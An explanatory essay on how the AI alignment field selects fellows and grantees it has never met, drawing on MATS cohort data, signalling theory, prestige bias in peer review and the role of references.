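# How the AI alignment field judges the research potential of people it has never met

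## Why a stranger's research potential is hard to judge

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and of detecting when they do not. Much of it is experimental, with researchers training language models, examining their internal workings and testing how they behave. Some of it is closer to mathematics, and related policy work has developed alongside it. The field is young, and the people who run its programmes, funds and research teams are closely connected.

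Most newcomers who want to do research enter the field through fellowships, which pay them to work under an established researcher for a few months in the hope that a job or further funding will follow. MATS, a large fellowship, advertised a ten-week round for autumn 2026 with a stipend of $5,000 a month, $8,000 a month for computing, and housing, meals and travel. Its mentors come from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and from nonprofits such as Redwood Research. The mentors decide whom to take, and the programme's staff help them sift applications. Other newcomers ask a foundation for a grant, which a professional grantmaker investigates, or apply directly to a laboratory, where a hiring manager decides.

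All of these people are trying to estimate research potential, meaning how good a person's research would be after some training and support. The person's work so far is often weak evidence of this. Chan (2023), in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, gives the example of research taste, the ability to pick questions worth working on. Almost everyone starts out with poorly thought-out ideas and gets better with practice, so a beginner's bad ideas reveal little about their potential.

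Research potential is hardest to judge in outsiders, whom no established person in the field knows or can vouch for. According to a 2023 forum post proposing an online tree of skill tests, the field has no reliable way to gauge the potential of someone it has never met. Programmes would like to have one, and MATS promises in its call for winter 2027 applicants to look for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook.

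### More applicants for each place

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of everyone who began the process, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. The pool has also grown. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, part of an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026, counts 878 completed applications for cohort 7.0 and 2,210 for cohort 10.0, which ran in summer 2026. Cohort 7.0 was a low point, however. Cohort 6.0 drew 1,184, so the pool had not quite doubled by cohort 10.0. Counts for the two rounds since then do not appear to be public.

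Cohort 10.0 ended with 126 offers, or 5.7% of completed applications. This is probably a further tightening, because the comparable earlier figure is 7%, not 4.3%.

Some fellowships are more selective than MATS. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of the field's hiring needs, Żurek (2026) reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and she expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish such programmes in 2026. The acceptance rates come from her own research, which was unpublished at the time, and she had been around the field for four months when she wrote the review. She also observes that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. Either the remaining applicants are too weak, or the programmes cannot tell which of them are good.

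### The dispute over vetting

In 2019 a forum post titled *EA is vetting-constrained* applied the same pair of explanations to effective altruism (EA), the philanthropic movement that supplies much of the money for alignment research. Its author posted anonymously at first, to avoid hurting projects that might need money from the funders being criticised. The movement had billions of dollars in total and a surplus of able people looking for work, and the author estimated that at least 10 to 20 budding organisations would gladly use the money to hire them. Yet few new organisations were getting funded. Grantmakers may have thought the newcomers weren't good enough, or they may have lacked the staff to find out, and so held off or funded somebody established.

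The author suspected a mixture of explanations and had two anecdotes supporting the second. One grantmaker told a rejected startup that it lacked the expertise to evaluate that kind of project, so it relied more on the strength of references. Another startup approached four grantmakers, and three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision several times and at one point admitted that it lacked the capacity to review the application adequately.

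Founders who failed to get money are not the best judges of why, and grantmakers who replied saw it differently. The manager of a fund for projects that build up the movement had received fewer applications than expected and had spare time for vetting. The fund backed roughly a quarter of its applicants and confidently rejected about half. The remaining quarter seemed borderline, and a closer look usually confirmed the first impression. A year later, the fund was still getting only about 12 applications a round. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, thought the post was roughly right in direction but wrong about the mechanism. In this grantmaker's view, the easy grants had already been made, and each further one took more effort because the case was confusing, the team was inexperienced, or nobody at the foundation knew the people. The grantmaker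 also suspected that lowering the bar would do harm, but could not easily say why.

Another commenter thought the main shortage was of time from senior people with expert knowledge, which hiring more grantmakers would do little to relieve. Somebody objected that venture capitalists are seldom leading experts in what they fund and rely largely on the strength of the founding team. That objection is less helpful than it seems, because a funder has trouble judging a team's strength when it does not know the people.

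Much of this disagreement comes from people describing programs with very different numbers of applicants. Vetting is a problem for a fellowship with 2,000 applicants a round, but not for a fund with 12.

By 2026 the complaint had returned, this time about AI safety specifically. Żurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker, that 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. They distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year and often don't pursue promising opportunities because they lack time. Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, and in May it extended the deadline of a hiring round for grantmakers because too few people had applied.

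Sceptics asked why money should go unspent because of a shortage of grantmakers when another fund takes on temporary evaluators who direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. Coefficient Giving answered that reading applications is the smaller part of the job. Its staff increasingly work out what the field is missing and then headhunt a founder to supply it, which takes far more time per grant. If that is right, hiring more grantmakers would get more money spent, but it is less clear that it would help outsiders much, because grantmakers can only headhunt people they have heard of.

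### What makes alignment a hard case

Every employer has to judge strangers, but the worst difficulty specific to alignment is that its researchers disagree about what counts as progress. A commenter on Chan's post pointed out that many safety researchers consider most of some colleagues' work roughly useless or even harmful. Someone assessing a newcomer can therefore easily end up judging the newcomer's choice of topic instead. The disagreement extends to the field's best-known results. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has been good or bad for safety.

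Feedback is also slow. The field ultimately wants a lower risk of catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly in the near term. Even nearer results, such as new organisations and influential research, usually appear 6 to 18 months after a fellowship ends, according to estimates by MATS staff, who consider these the programme's most important products. By then, a programme that runs three rounds a year will have picked several more cohorts using methods it has not been able to check.

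It may also be that a few people produce most of the value. One organiser of short training courses guesses that the best three participants out of 15 often have more impact than the other 12 combined. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* argues for recruiting other kinds of staff, partly on the grounds that additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10% of research talent. These are impressions, and the concentration would be hard to measure for the reasons just given. If they are even roughly right, a method that sorts the middle of the pool well but misses the top is not much use.

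Research potential is harder to judge from a distance. Another reader of Chan's post, who had mentored newcomers living far from the field's centres in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, described people who had contact with the field only through text and an occasional call. According to a late-2024 comment on the same post, assessors were by then relying more on rules of thumb because more people wanted to join and more mentors had returned to their own research.

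### Signals, criteria and a worked example

A signal is anything an assessor can observe that is statistically related to ability, such as a degree, a test score or a recommendation. Testing how good a signal is requires a criterion, which is a later outcome such as a mentor's rating at the end of a fellowship or a count of publications. The signal's predictive validity is the correlation between the score at selection and later performance. A validity of 0 means the score doesn't help predict performance, and a validity of 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that the score accounts for, so a score with a validity of 0.5 accounts for a quarter of the variation.

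When the outcome is yes or no, analysts often use the AUC ("area under the curve") instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

How many mistakes a programme makes depends on how rare good candidates are, as well as on how accurate its test is. Suppose 2,000 people apply, 100 of them are outstanding, and the test catches 60% of the outstanding applicants and wrongly passes 10% of the rest. It would then pass 60 outstanding applicants and 190 others.

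| | Outstanding | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test passes them | 60 | 190 | 250 |
| Test fails them | 40 | 1,710 | 1,750 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Of the 250 people who pass, 60 (24%) are outstanding, compared with the 12 or 13 expected if 250 people were chosen at random. But about three in four of those who pass are not what the programme is looking for, and the programme turns away 40 outstanding people. This happens even though the test is decent, with an AUC of 0.75 when ties count as half.

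The test passes so many of the wrong people mainly because outstanding applicants are rare. If only 20 of the 2,000 were outstanding, the same test would pass 12 of them along with 198 others, so fewer than 6% of those who passed would be the right people. In the original example, finding the 40 outstanding applicants whom the test missed would mean rereading all 1,750 failed applications. That would take about 290 hours at 10 minutes each, which is about what Chan says reviewers spend in the first round for Berkeley's AI doctoral programme.

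### Two kinds of mistake

The 190 and the 40 are different kinds of error, and a programme learns only about its wrong acceptances. When it accepts the wrong person, the fellow struggles, a mentor loses months that could have gone to somebody better, and the staff hear about it. MATS staff particularly worry about this because good mentors are scarcer than good fellows and volunteer their time. Some organisations in the field would rather leave a post empty than risk filling it with the wrong person.

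A wrong rejection leaves almost no evidence, because the rejected applicant goes on to do something else. An evaluator who audited 17 AI safety talent programmes found none that had published any follow-up of the applicants it rejected, although all of them had those applicants' scores and addresses.

The field learns about wrong rejections from people who carried on despite them. A workshop organiser told Chan in 2015 that he was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety, and OpenAI rejected him for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview. He went on to work at Redwood Research and at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Beth Barnes, whose account he appends to his own, never got an interview for an internship at a large technology company. An AI laboratory later declined to extend her fixed-term role and offered her a very junior operations job.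 By 2023 she was running the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project. These accounts show that good people get rejected, but not how often, because people who give up don't publish similar accounts. Chan says he has spoken to a few people who gave up after MATS or a similar programme rejected them.

An assessor who hears only about wrong acceptances will tend to grow stricter, and will seem to be right. Suppose the programme in the example adds a second test with the same error rates, independent of the first. Now 36 outstanding people and 19 others get through, so the share of good picks rises from 24% to 65%. Every mentor notices the improvement, but nobody notices that the number of outstanding people rejected has risen from 40 to 64.

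Whether the trade is worth making depends on how full the programme is. If every place goes to someone good, a programme that rejects an outstanding person loses the difference between that person's work and the work of whoever took the place, which may be small. If places stay empty, as Żurek reports of many fellowships, it loses everything the person would have done.

### The MATS 10.0 data

Much of the field's own evidence on selection comes from cohort 10.0 of MATS. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes it as the programme's largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It was also the first with a centralised review. Earlier, each "stream", meaning a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda, had reviewed its own applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts:

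| Point reached | People | Share of previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | |
| Passed Stage 1 | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached Stage 3 | 804 | 40% |
| At least one stream engaged with them | 519 | 65% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 36% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 67% |

In Stage 1, applicants described their background and motivation and chose research tracks, and a large language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum bar. In Stage 2, a language model graded the remaining applicants' materials against set rubrics. For the empirical track, which about three quarters of applicants had chosen, these grades formed a composite score weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. Technical execution was 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The composite score largely determined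 who advanced, though MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* mentions three other routes for people who missed the bar. In Stage 3, applicants applied to particular streams, which could interview them or give them a work test before ranking those they would accept. The 63 people who were ranked but got no offer went on a waiting list.

The biggest cut, 1,187 people, came at the stage where a language model did the grading. The scoring formula also lowered the scores of applicants with less relevant experience. MATS multiplied the research-skills grade by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with full marks for everything but only distant experience would have scored 80 out of 100.

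These counts come from a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026, for which MATS (2026) is the overview. The overview is unsigned and has not been peer reviewed, and there is no sign that MATS has published it among its own reports or revised it since. It seems to be a working document for whoever was designing the next round, with recommendations and a list of problems in the data.

The analysis has much more evidence on applicants than on fellows. Cohort 10.0 had only just begun and had no mentor ratings, so all the evidence on later performance comes from fellows in cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. Those cohorts are small. MATS's *Summer 2025* gives the size of the summer 2025 cohort as 98 fellows. There are 31 analyses with no overall correction for the number of comparisons, so some results will look striking by luck. The analysis treats a finding as solid mainly when it recurs across cohorts, which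 is a sensible rule for readers too.

The tables are also more reliable than the commentary on them. In the section on the applicant pool, the text describes the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree as growing across cohorts, but the table shows it falling from 44% to 35%. In the section on the stages, the text describes compute-infrastructure applicants as having higher pass rates than empirical applicants at most stages, but the table shows lower rates at every stage.

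For cohort 10.0, the main criterion is whether at least one stream ranked the applicant, which records what mentors wanted rather than how anyone's research turned out. On that criterion, the composite score has an AUC of 0.82 across the whole pool and 0.68 among the applicants who reached Stage 3. The first figure is partly circular, because a low composite usually kept people out of Stage 3, where the ranking took place. The second is distorted by range restriction. Most low scorers had already been removed, so the remaining scores vary less, which weakens their measured relationship with being ranked. The composite's real ability to identify the people mentors want probably lies between the two figures.

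MATS changed this procedure for winter 2027. It added a 20-minute reasoning test to the first application, and empirical applicants who advance must take one or two standardised assessments, of research taste and technical skill, before they apply to any stream.

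## What degrees, publications and employers show

A credential is a signal that an institution issues, such as a degree, a publication or a job at a known employer. Credentials save assessors time because someone else has already done part of the assessment. A university has marked the exams, a conference has reviewed the paper, or an employer has interviewed the candidate and kept them on. MATS tells prospective applicants that the strongest candidates have a track record of research or relevant competence, as well as credible references. It suggests, among other options, a master's degree or doctorate in AI safety with a strong supervisor, but it also counts blog posts and open-source projects as evidence.

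### How a degree carries information

An employer can learn something from a degree even if the student learned nothing useful. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic explanation. In its model, an employer can't observe how productive applicants are until some time after hiring them. Less able applicants produce 1 and able ones produce 2. Anyone can get a degree, but the fees, time and effort add up to y for a less able person and only y/2 for an able one. The employer believes that people with the degree produce 2 and people without it produce 1, and pays them accordingly.

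A less able person earns 1 without the degree. With it, they would earn 2 but pay y, so they would be worse off if y is above 1. An able person with the degree keeps 2 − y/2, which is better than 1 if y is below 2. So if y is between 1 and 2, only able people get the degree, and the employer's belief is right. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. If y is below 1, less able people get the degree too, and if y is above 2, even able people don't get it. Within the range, a more demanding degree costs able people more without sorting people any better.

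The sorting depends on the degree being cheaper for able people. Spence noted that random variation in costs would blur the signal, and he left costs that differ between groups to a later book. Suppose an able person from a poor country also faces a cost of y. They learn as easily as other able people, but the fees, the visa and the years without income are harder to bear. With y at 1.5, the choices are as follows:

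| | Keeps without degree | Keeps with degree | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able person | 1 | 0.5 | Skips it |
| Able person | 1 | 1.25 | Gets it |
| Able person from a poor country | 1 | 0.5 | Skips it |

The employer takes the third person for less able and pays them 1, although they would produce 2.

This failure is hard to see in the averages. Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are less able, 450 are able and face ordinary costs, and 50 are able but come from poor countries. All 450 people with the degree are able, compared with 50 of the 550 without it. The correlation between having the degree and being able is 0.90, which would be extraordinary for a real selection method, yet the degree misses all 50 able people from poor countries. Even if the employer noticed them and raised the pay of everyone without a degree to that group's average productivity, about 1.09, nobody would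 change their decision about whether to get the degree.

The employer in Spence's model hires some people without degrees and sees what they produce, but a fellowship that turns them away doesn't see what they would produce there. Spence recognized that this could happen to employers too, because an employer whose beliefs drive a group out of the market gets no experience that might change those beliefs.

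In another of his examples, men and women are equally able and face the same costs, but the employer judges each group by its own past members. Able men may then need a degree at level 1.1 and able women one at level 1.9, and this gap can last indefinitely. Applicants from a university whose graduates the field has rarely seen could be in a similar position.

An assessor who knew that credentials were harder to get in the poor country could require less of people there. If less able people there faced a cost of 2y, any requirement between 0.5 and 1 would separate them from the more able. But the assessor would have to know how hard a credential was to get in a country they may know little about.

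### Legible geniuses

Spence also allowed that a signal may work for one kind of job and not another, because the ability that makes a degree easy may not be the one the job needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks impressive achievements in other fields have this problem as signals of alignment ability. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he argues that a funder could pay "geniuses" with legible accomplishments $5 million each and still not get great alignment work. Legible accomplishments are achievements in fields where it quickly becomes clear which results are good, and would presumably include a mathematics olympiad medal.

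He gives three reasons. People who excel when feedback is quick may not do equally well without it. They also chose a field in which their talent would be easy to see, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And they probably lack whatever makes someone good at alignment, because it is rare. He adds that they can't tell good alignment work from bad, and that their funders can't either unless he checks it for them.

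The point about feedback is the most substantial, but how much it matters depends on the kind of research. A theorist trying to foresee how a future system will fail may wait years to learn whether the work was any good, while somebody who trains and tests language models can often see results within days. In a separate forum discussion, a commenter who had screened candidates for both financial trading and AI research thought that machine-learning safety work needed much the same skills as other machine-learning research, except that safety researchers more often have to turn a vague intuition into a formal problem and have to be their own harshest critics. The commenter thought both abilities were fairly easy to assess by reading people's past work and talking to them.

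Yudkowsky would probably reply that work with quick feedback is mostly not the work that matters. Elsewhere in the list, he complains that almost everyone in the field works on problems where they can appear to succeed. Other critics call this streetlighting, after the person who searches for lost keys where the light is good. Defenders answer that useful research often begins with trying something simple and getting a surprising result. Whether success in ordinary machine learning predicts success in alignment therefore depends partly on which alignment research is useful.

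The point about choosing a legible field seems weaker. The choice reflects people's priorities more than their ability, and many make it before they have heard of alignment. It is also a poor reason to doubt outsiders, because somebody without money or connections may be unable to get hired without achievements that strangers can recognise.

The point about rarity is probably true, but legible geniuses could still be a better place to look than the general population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 people has the necessary ability, but 1 in 100 legible geniuses does. Then 99 out of 100 geniuses would disappoint, but a genius would still be a hundred times as likely as a random person to have the ability. Yudkowsky concedes something like this when he agrees that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially if they are still in their 20s,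 are more likely than a random person to make core contributions.

At $5 million each, though, finding one such person would cost $500 million on these numbers, and the funder might not know which of the 100 it was. The argument is therefore fairly strong against paying large sums on the basis of credentials alone, but much weaker against using credentials to decide which applications to read carefully.

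Yudkowsky has more hope for separating large rewards for good work already done from advances to people who might do good work. Rewards after the fact remove the need to predict anyone's potential, but people who can't afford to work unpaid will struggle to compete for them. His own test of a peer is whether they could write his list without prompting. That test is even less practical for a selection committee, because nobody can demonstrate this ability now that he has published the list.

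### Why the best on paper are often not the best

Even when a credential measures something that alignment research needs, the people with the most impressive credentials are often not the best researchers. Lewis (2014) illustrates the general pattern with basketball in *Why the tails come apart*. Height helps, and the average NBA player is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but Lewis points out that many thousands of American men are taller than that and don't play in the NBA. Basketball also requires agility and other abilities. Very few people are extremely tall, and most of them have ordinary agility. Many more people are merely very tall, so that group is large enough to include some who are also exceptionally agile.

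The same thing happens with any imperfect proxy. Suppose that publication records and research potential both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5. People whose publication records are three standard deviations above average, roughly the top 1 in 740, will have potential that is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and each has about a 4% chance of reaching three. Likewise, people whose potential is three standard deviations above average will have publication records that are on average only 1.5 above.

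A programme that considered only the top 2.3% of publication records would miss about 72% of the people in the top 2.3% for research potential. If it considered the top 16% of records, it would miss about 28% of them. This supports setting a fairly low bar for credentials and then using some other method to choose among the people who clear it.

Someone who does well on the usual hiring metrics has only a 4% chance of being a truly great researcher, but that is about 30 times the chance for a random member of the population. Some people in the field therefore go too far when they conclude that these metrics won't find such researchers at all.

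### How a famous name affects reviewers

Reading the candidate's work may not avoid these problems, because experiments on peer review suggest that credentials also influence how people judge the work they read.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an author's prominence affects researchers' willingness to review a paper. The team used a finance paper by two of its own members, Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. They submitted it to a finance journal and invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Some invitations named only Smith, some only Inoua, and some neither. According to *Pandora's Box*, an article that describes the experiment, 38.5% of those who saw Smith's name agreed to review, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's.

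People more interested in Smith might also have been more generous to him. To rule this out, Huber and colleagues took the reviewers who had accepted without seeing a name and randomly assigned them one of three versions of the same paper:

| Author shown on the paper | Reviewers recommending rejection |
|---|---|
| Smith, the laureate | 23% |
| Nobody | 48% |
| Inoua, the novice | 65% |

The laureate's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points compared with the anonymous version, and the novice's name raised it by 17. Because the text was identical, differences in quality can't explain these gaps. The study tested only one paper, though, and few fellowship applicants compete against a Nobel laureate.

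*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Four committee members reviewed each paper. Two could see the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and two could not (double-blind review). Tomkins and colleagues estimated that single-blind reviewers' odds of recommending a paper were 1.63 times as high if it had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university and 2.10 times as high if it came from a top company. If a paper would otherwise have a 30% chance of a favourable review, a famous author would raise that to 41% and a top company to 47%.

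Reviewers at WSDM also bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who could see names bid more for papers from top universities and companies. Some of the difference may therefore come from which reviewers got which papers. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* warns that there are few controlled experiments on the subject and that their conclusions sometimes conflict.

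Studies disagree on whether reviewers penalize unknown authors as well as favoring famous ones, which matters particularly for outsiders. When ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, moved to double-blind review, ratings fell for the most-cited third of research groups, but Information Matters' *does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) reports no gain for the bottom third. Reviewers may have been favoring famous authors and treating all others much as they would anonymous ones. In the Nobel experiment, by contrast, the unknown author did worse than an anonymous one. If reviewers only favor famous authors, hiding names helps outsiders mainly by making the competition fairer, but if they also penalize unknown ones, it helps outsiders directly by removing that penalty.

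Recent studies of ICLR find much smaller effects than the Nobel experiment. Double-blind review there is imperfect because authors may post their paper publicly before the decision. In *Bias at the Borderline*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026) studied papers whose review scores left the decision to an area chair, a senior reviewer. Papers with no author from a top-25 computer science institution were accepted 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than other papers with equal scores. The gap was 3.4 points when a public version had revealed the authors and 0.2 points when none had. The overall gap in earlier years did not pass a strict test of statistical significance, but a 2.8-point gap in the 2026 round did.

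In the same study, the papers that area chairs accepted from less prestigious authors later received fewer citations than others with the same scores. If the chairs had been holding these authors to a higher standard, their accepted papers should have turned out better than the others. The chairs may have been using affiliation as a reasonably accurate guide to quality, much as Spence's employer uses a degree. Or well-known institutions may attract more citations for equally good papers. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

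Language models seem to have a similar tendency. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had five models rate 600 ICLR submissions, changing only the description of the author. Four of the models rated the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points higher, on average, when the description was of a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations rather than someone less established. On ICLR's 0-to-10 scale, this difference matters mostly for borderline papers, but it is still a reason for caution when a fellowship has a language model grade applications, as MATS did for cohort 10.0.

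Conference reviewers have a complete paper to read, but people assessing fellowship applications often have much less, so affiliations may influence them more.

### The case for publication records

Credentials could predict research performance quite well even if assessors favour prestigious authors too much.

There is some evidence that publications indicate research potential. The Scientist's *Postdocs Who Publish Hit Papers Are More Likely to Stay and Succeed* reports on a study of more than 45,000 careers across all academic disciplines. The number and impact of people's postdoctoral papers predicted their later academic success. However, this test somewhat favors publications, because academic success depends partly on them.

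The evidence closest to alignment comes from MATS, where reviewers scored each applicant's publication record in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. MATS calls this score the most consistent predictor across cohorts of mentors' ratings and later publications, and recommends keeping it, although the underlying results are less clear.

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* combines several pieces of information from the application into one prediction of whether a fellow went on to publish:

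| Cohort | Fellows | Published afterwards | AUC | Used publication-record score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 42 | 26 | 0.72 | No |
| 7.0 | 26 | 18 | 0.76 | No |
| 8.0 | 21 | 10 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 9.0 | 87 | 13 | 0.75 | Yes |

The publication-record score contributed more than any other feature in the two cohorts that had it. But predictions for the earlier cohorts, which lacked the score and relied on features such as education and a coding test, were about as accurate. This comparison is rough because the cohorts differ in other ways. The samples are also so small that the plausible range for cohort 8.0's AUC runs from 0.56, barely better than guessing, to 0.97. MATS also tested each prediction on the same fellows used to construct it, which makes the results look better than they would for new applicants.

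The results for mentors' ratings are weaker still. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the application features together account for 8% of the variation in ratings for cohort 7.0, 34% for 8.0 and 26% for 9.0. The improvement coincides with the addition of reviewers' scores, including one for publication record. This is encouraging, but adding features always improves the fit to a small sample. No feature was consistently strong across all three cohorts, though the analysis singles out research independence as promising. It concludes that applications might identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that ranking the top fifth is largely guesswork.

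So the claim that publication record is the most consistent predictor rests on two cohorts, and is better supported for later publications than for mentors' ratings. The ratings are also an imperfect measure. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that mentors' ratings of four qualities mostly reflect a single overall impression, which a fellow's publications could help create.

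These results may understate the value of credentials because they include only people whom MATS accepted. Applicants with thin publication records presumably had to be impressive in some other way to get in.

### Ability or access

A good publication record shows that somebody can do research, but it may also show that they had help. A first paper is much easier to write with a supervisor who can suggest a manageable question and colleagues who know what reviewers expect. Some projects also need computing that a student can't pay for. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an institution's standing predicts how productive its researchers are, even after accounting for their individual characteristics.

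Fellowships add to the difference. By the time of the MATS analysis, 26 of the 42 fellows tracked from cohort 6.0 had published after the programme. In a survey of 123 alumni summarised in MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)*, respondents most often credited the programme with connections and a stronger résumé, and less often with directly developing their skills. The survey was voluntary, so respondents were probably more successful and engaged than average. Even so, two equally able people could have quite different publication records two years later if only one of them gets a place. The next selection committee may then mistake the effect of that place for a difference in ability.

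Access is unlikely to be the whole explanation. All MATS fellows have a mentor, so if those with better publication records also do better during the programme, it can't simply be because the others have no supervision. But the fellows with better records may have learned useful skills from an earlier supervisor. A mentor who needs help with a project this summer has good reason to value those skills wherever they came from. They are weaker evidence of research potential, because an outsider might learn them quickly if taught. Later publications are even harder to interpret, since some may come from projects that fellows had already begun with former colleagues.

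To tell ability from access, assessors would need to compare people with similar records but different opportunities, such as someone who wrote a single paper in a leading laboratory and someone who wrote a single paper alone at a university with no AI research group. If people like the second tended to do better as fellows, assessors should give them more credit for the same achievement. The signalling model gives some reason to expect this, because a person who faces more obstacles needs more ability for the same credential to be worth getting. MATS's analysis does not make this comparison. Its scoring formula for cohort 10.0, which marked down less relevant experience, could even work against the person who wrote the paper alone, however difficult the paper was to produce.

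## References and personal networks

A publication record often doesn't show how much of the work was the applicant's own, but a supervisor usually knows. Supervisors remember who thought of the question, what the applicant did when the experiment failed, and how much prodding it took to get the paper finished. Hardly any of this appears in the paper, and applicants have a reason to overstate their own part.

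Referees can also be generous, because they tend to like the people they write for and nobody rewards or fines them for how those people turn out. If anything restrains them, it is their reputation. A researcher who recommends a student to the same programme every year will lose its trust if the students keep disappointing, but someone who expects to write to it only once has little to lose. The programme can also compare a regular referee's letters with each other and with how the students did. The same praise is therefore better evidence when it comes from a referee the programme already knows, and outsiders don't have such a referee.

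The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants to individuals. One of its managers has described turning down a proposal partly because it would be good only if somebody carried it out exceptionally well, and the applicant had neither a track record in the area nor a referee whom the manager trusted to be calibrated. A calibrated referee is one whose praise matches how good people turn out to be.

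A physicist then asked how the fund would judge someone whose doctorate was in another subject. The manager would consider whether the person's work was impressive for its own field, their academic credentials and what their referees said. A lot also depended on whether the proposal made sense and how the person came across in conversation. The manager set a lower bar for such people than for research proposals from people they already knew, because a grant to test someone's fit might in effect buy a lifetime of good research. An applicant without a referee can therefore still succeed if the assessor has time to talk to them, but a fellowship with 2,200 applicants can't talk to most of them.

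### The chain of trust at MATS

MATS staff are not experts in every branch of alignment research, so they rely on a sequence of personal judgements that they call a "chain of trust". Advisers choose the mentors, mentors choose the fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects. Staff oversee each step.

For the winter 2024–25 round of MATS, 87 researchers applied to be mentors. They wanted a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. To find advisers who could rate the prospective mentors, the staff listed about 100 people, invited about 30 and ended up with 12, who came from safety nonprofits, AI companies' safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers. The median prospective mentor received ratings from four advisers. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some people with averages between 5 and 7 to widen the range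 of research, partly because it suspected that its advisers had biases.

This gives MATS expert judgement from people who would never have time to read 2,000 applications. But the advisers' opinions also affect applicants they never see. If most advisers think little of a line of research, fewer of its mentors get in, and a newcomer who would be good at it may have nobody to apply to, even if the remaining mentors are fair. Choosing some mentors from the 5-to-7 band is a sensible precaution, but it helps only if the staff notice which lines of research are missing.

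The chain is also hard to check from outside. MATS at first described its advisers only in aggregate, by the kind of organisation they worked for and their research areas. One reader objected that this wasn't enough information to judge whether to trust the advisers. MATS had promised them anonymity so that they would rate people candidly, but it later published some of their names.

### Referees in the MATS data

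Applicants to cohort 10.0 could name up to two referees, and mentors could see what the referees wrote when they reviewed applications in Stage 3. For MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, a language model sorted the referees into eight types according to where they worked. These are the results for five of them:

| Where the referee worked | Applicants with such a referee | Share ranked | Share of all other applicants ranked |
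|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| University, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

The gap is widest for AI safety organisations, but the 7.2% figure exaggerates it a little because it includes 412 people with no recorded referee. Mentors ranked only three of them, and many had probably left the process before they needed to name a referee. Mentors ranked 8.9% of applicants who had at least one referee but none at a safety organisation. Applicants with a referee at one were still more than twice as likely to be ranked.

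Some of this gap probably reflects real differences in quality. People who have worked at a safety organisation have often learned skills that mentors need, and somebody there thought them worth taking on. Their referees know what the work involves, so they may also write more useful letters. But mentors may simply prefer people whom their friends and colleagues vouch for. The cohort 10.0 data can't separate these explanations.

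Applicants do not need a referee at a safety organisation, though. Of the 189 whom mentors ranked, 140 had no such referee. Among empirical applicants in Stage 3, whether someone had one gives an AUC of only 0.57, and adding the number and types of all their referees raises it to 0.63.

If mentors favour people with well-connected referees by accepting weaker applicants among them, those fellows should perform worse than others. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compares the two groups among 86 fellows in cohort 9.0, the only cohort with data on both referees and mentor ratings. The 32 with a referee at a safety organisation had an average mentor rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for the other 54. If there were favouritism, we would expect the opposite, but the difference is small. MATS doesn't report how widely the ratings vary. If their standard deviation is about one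 point, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in eight.

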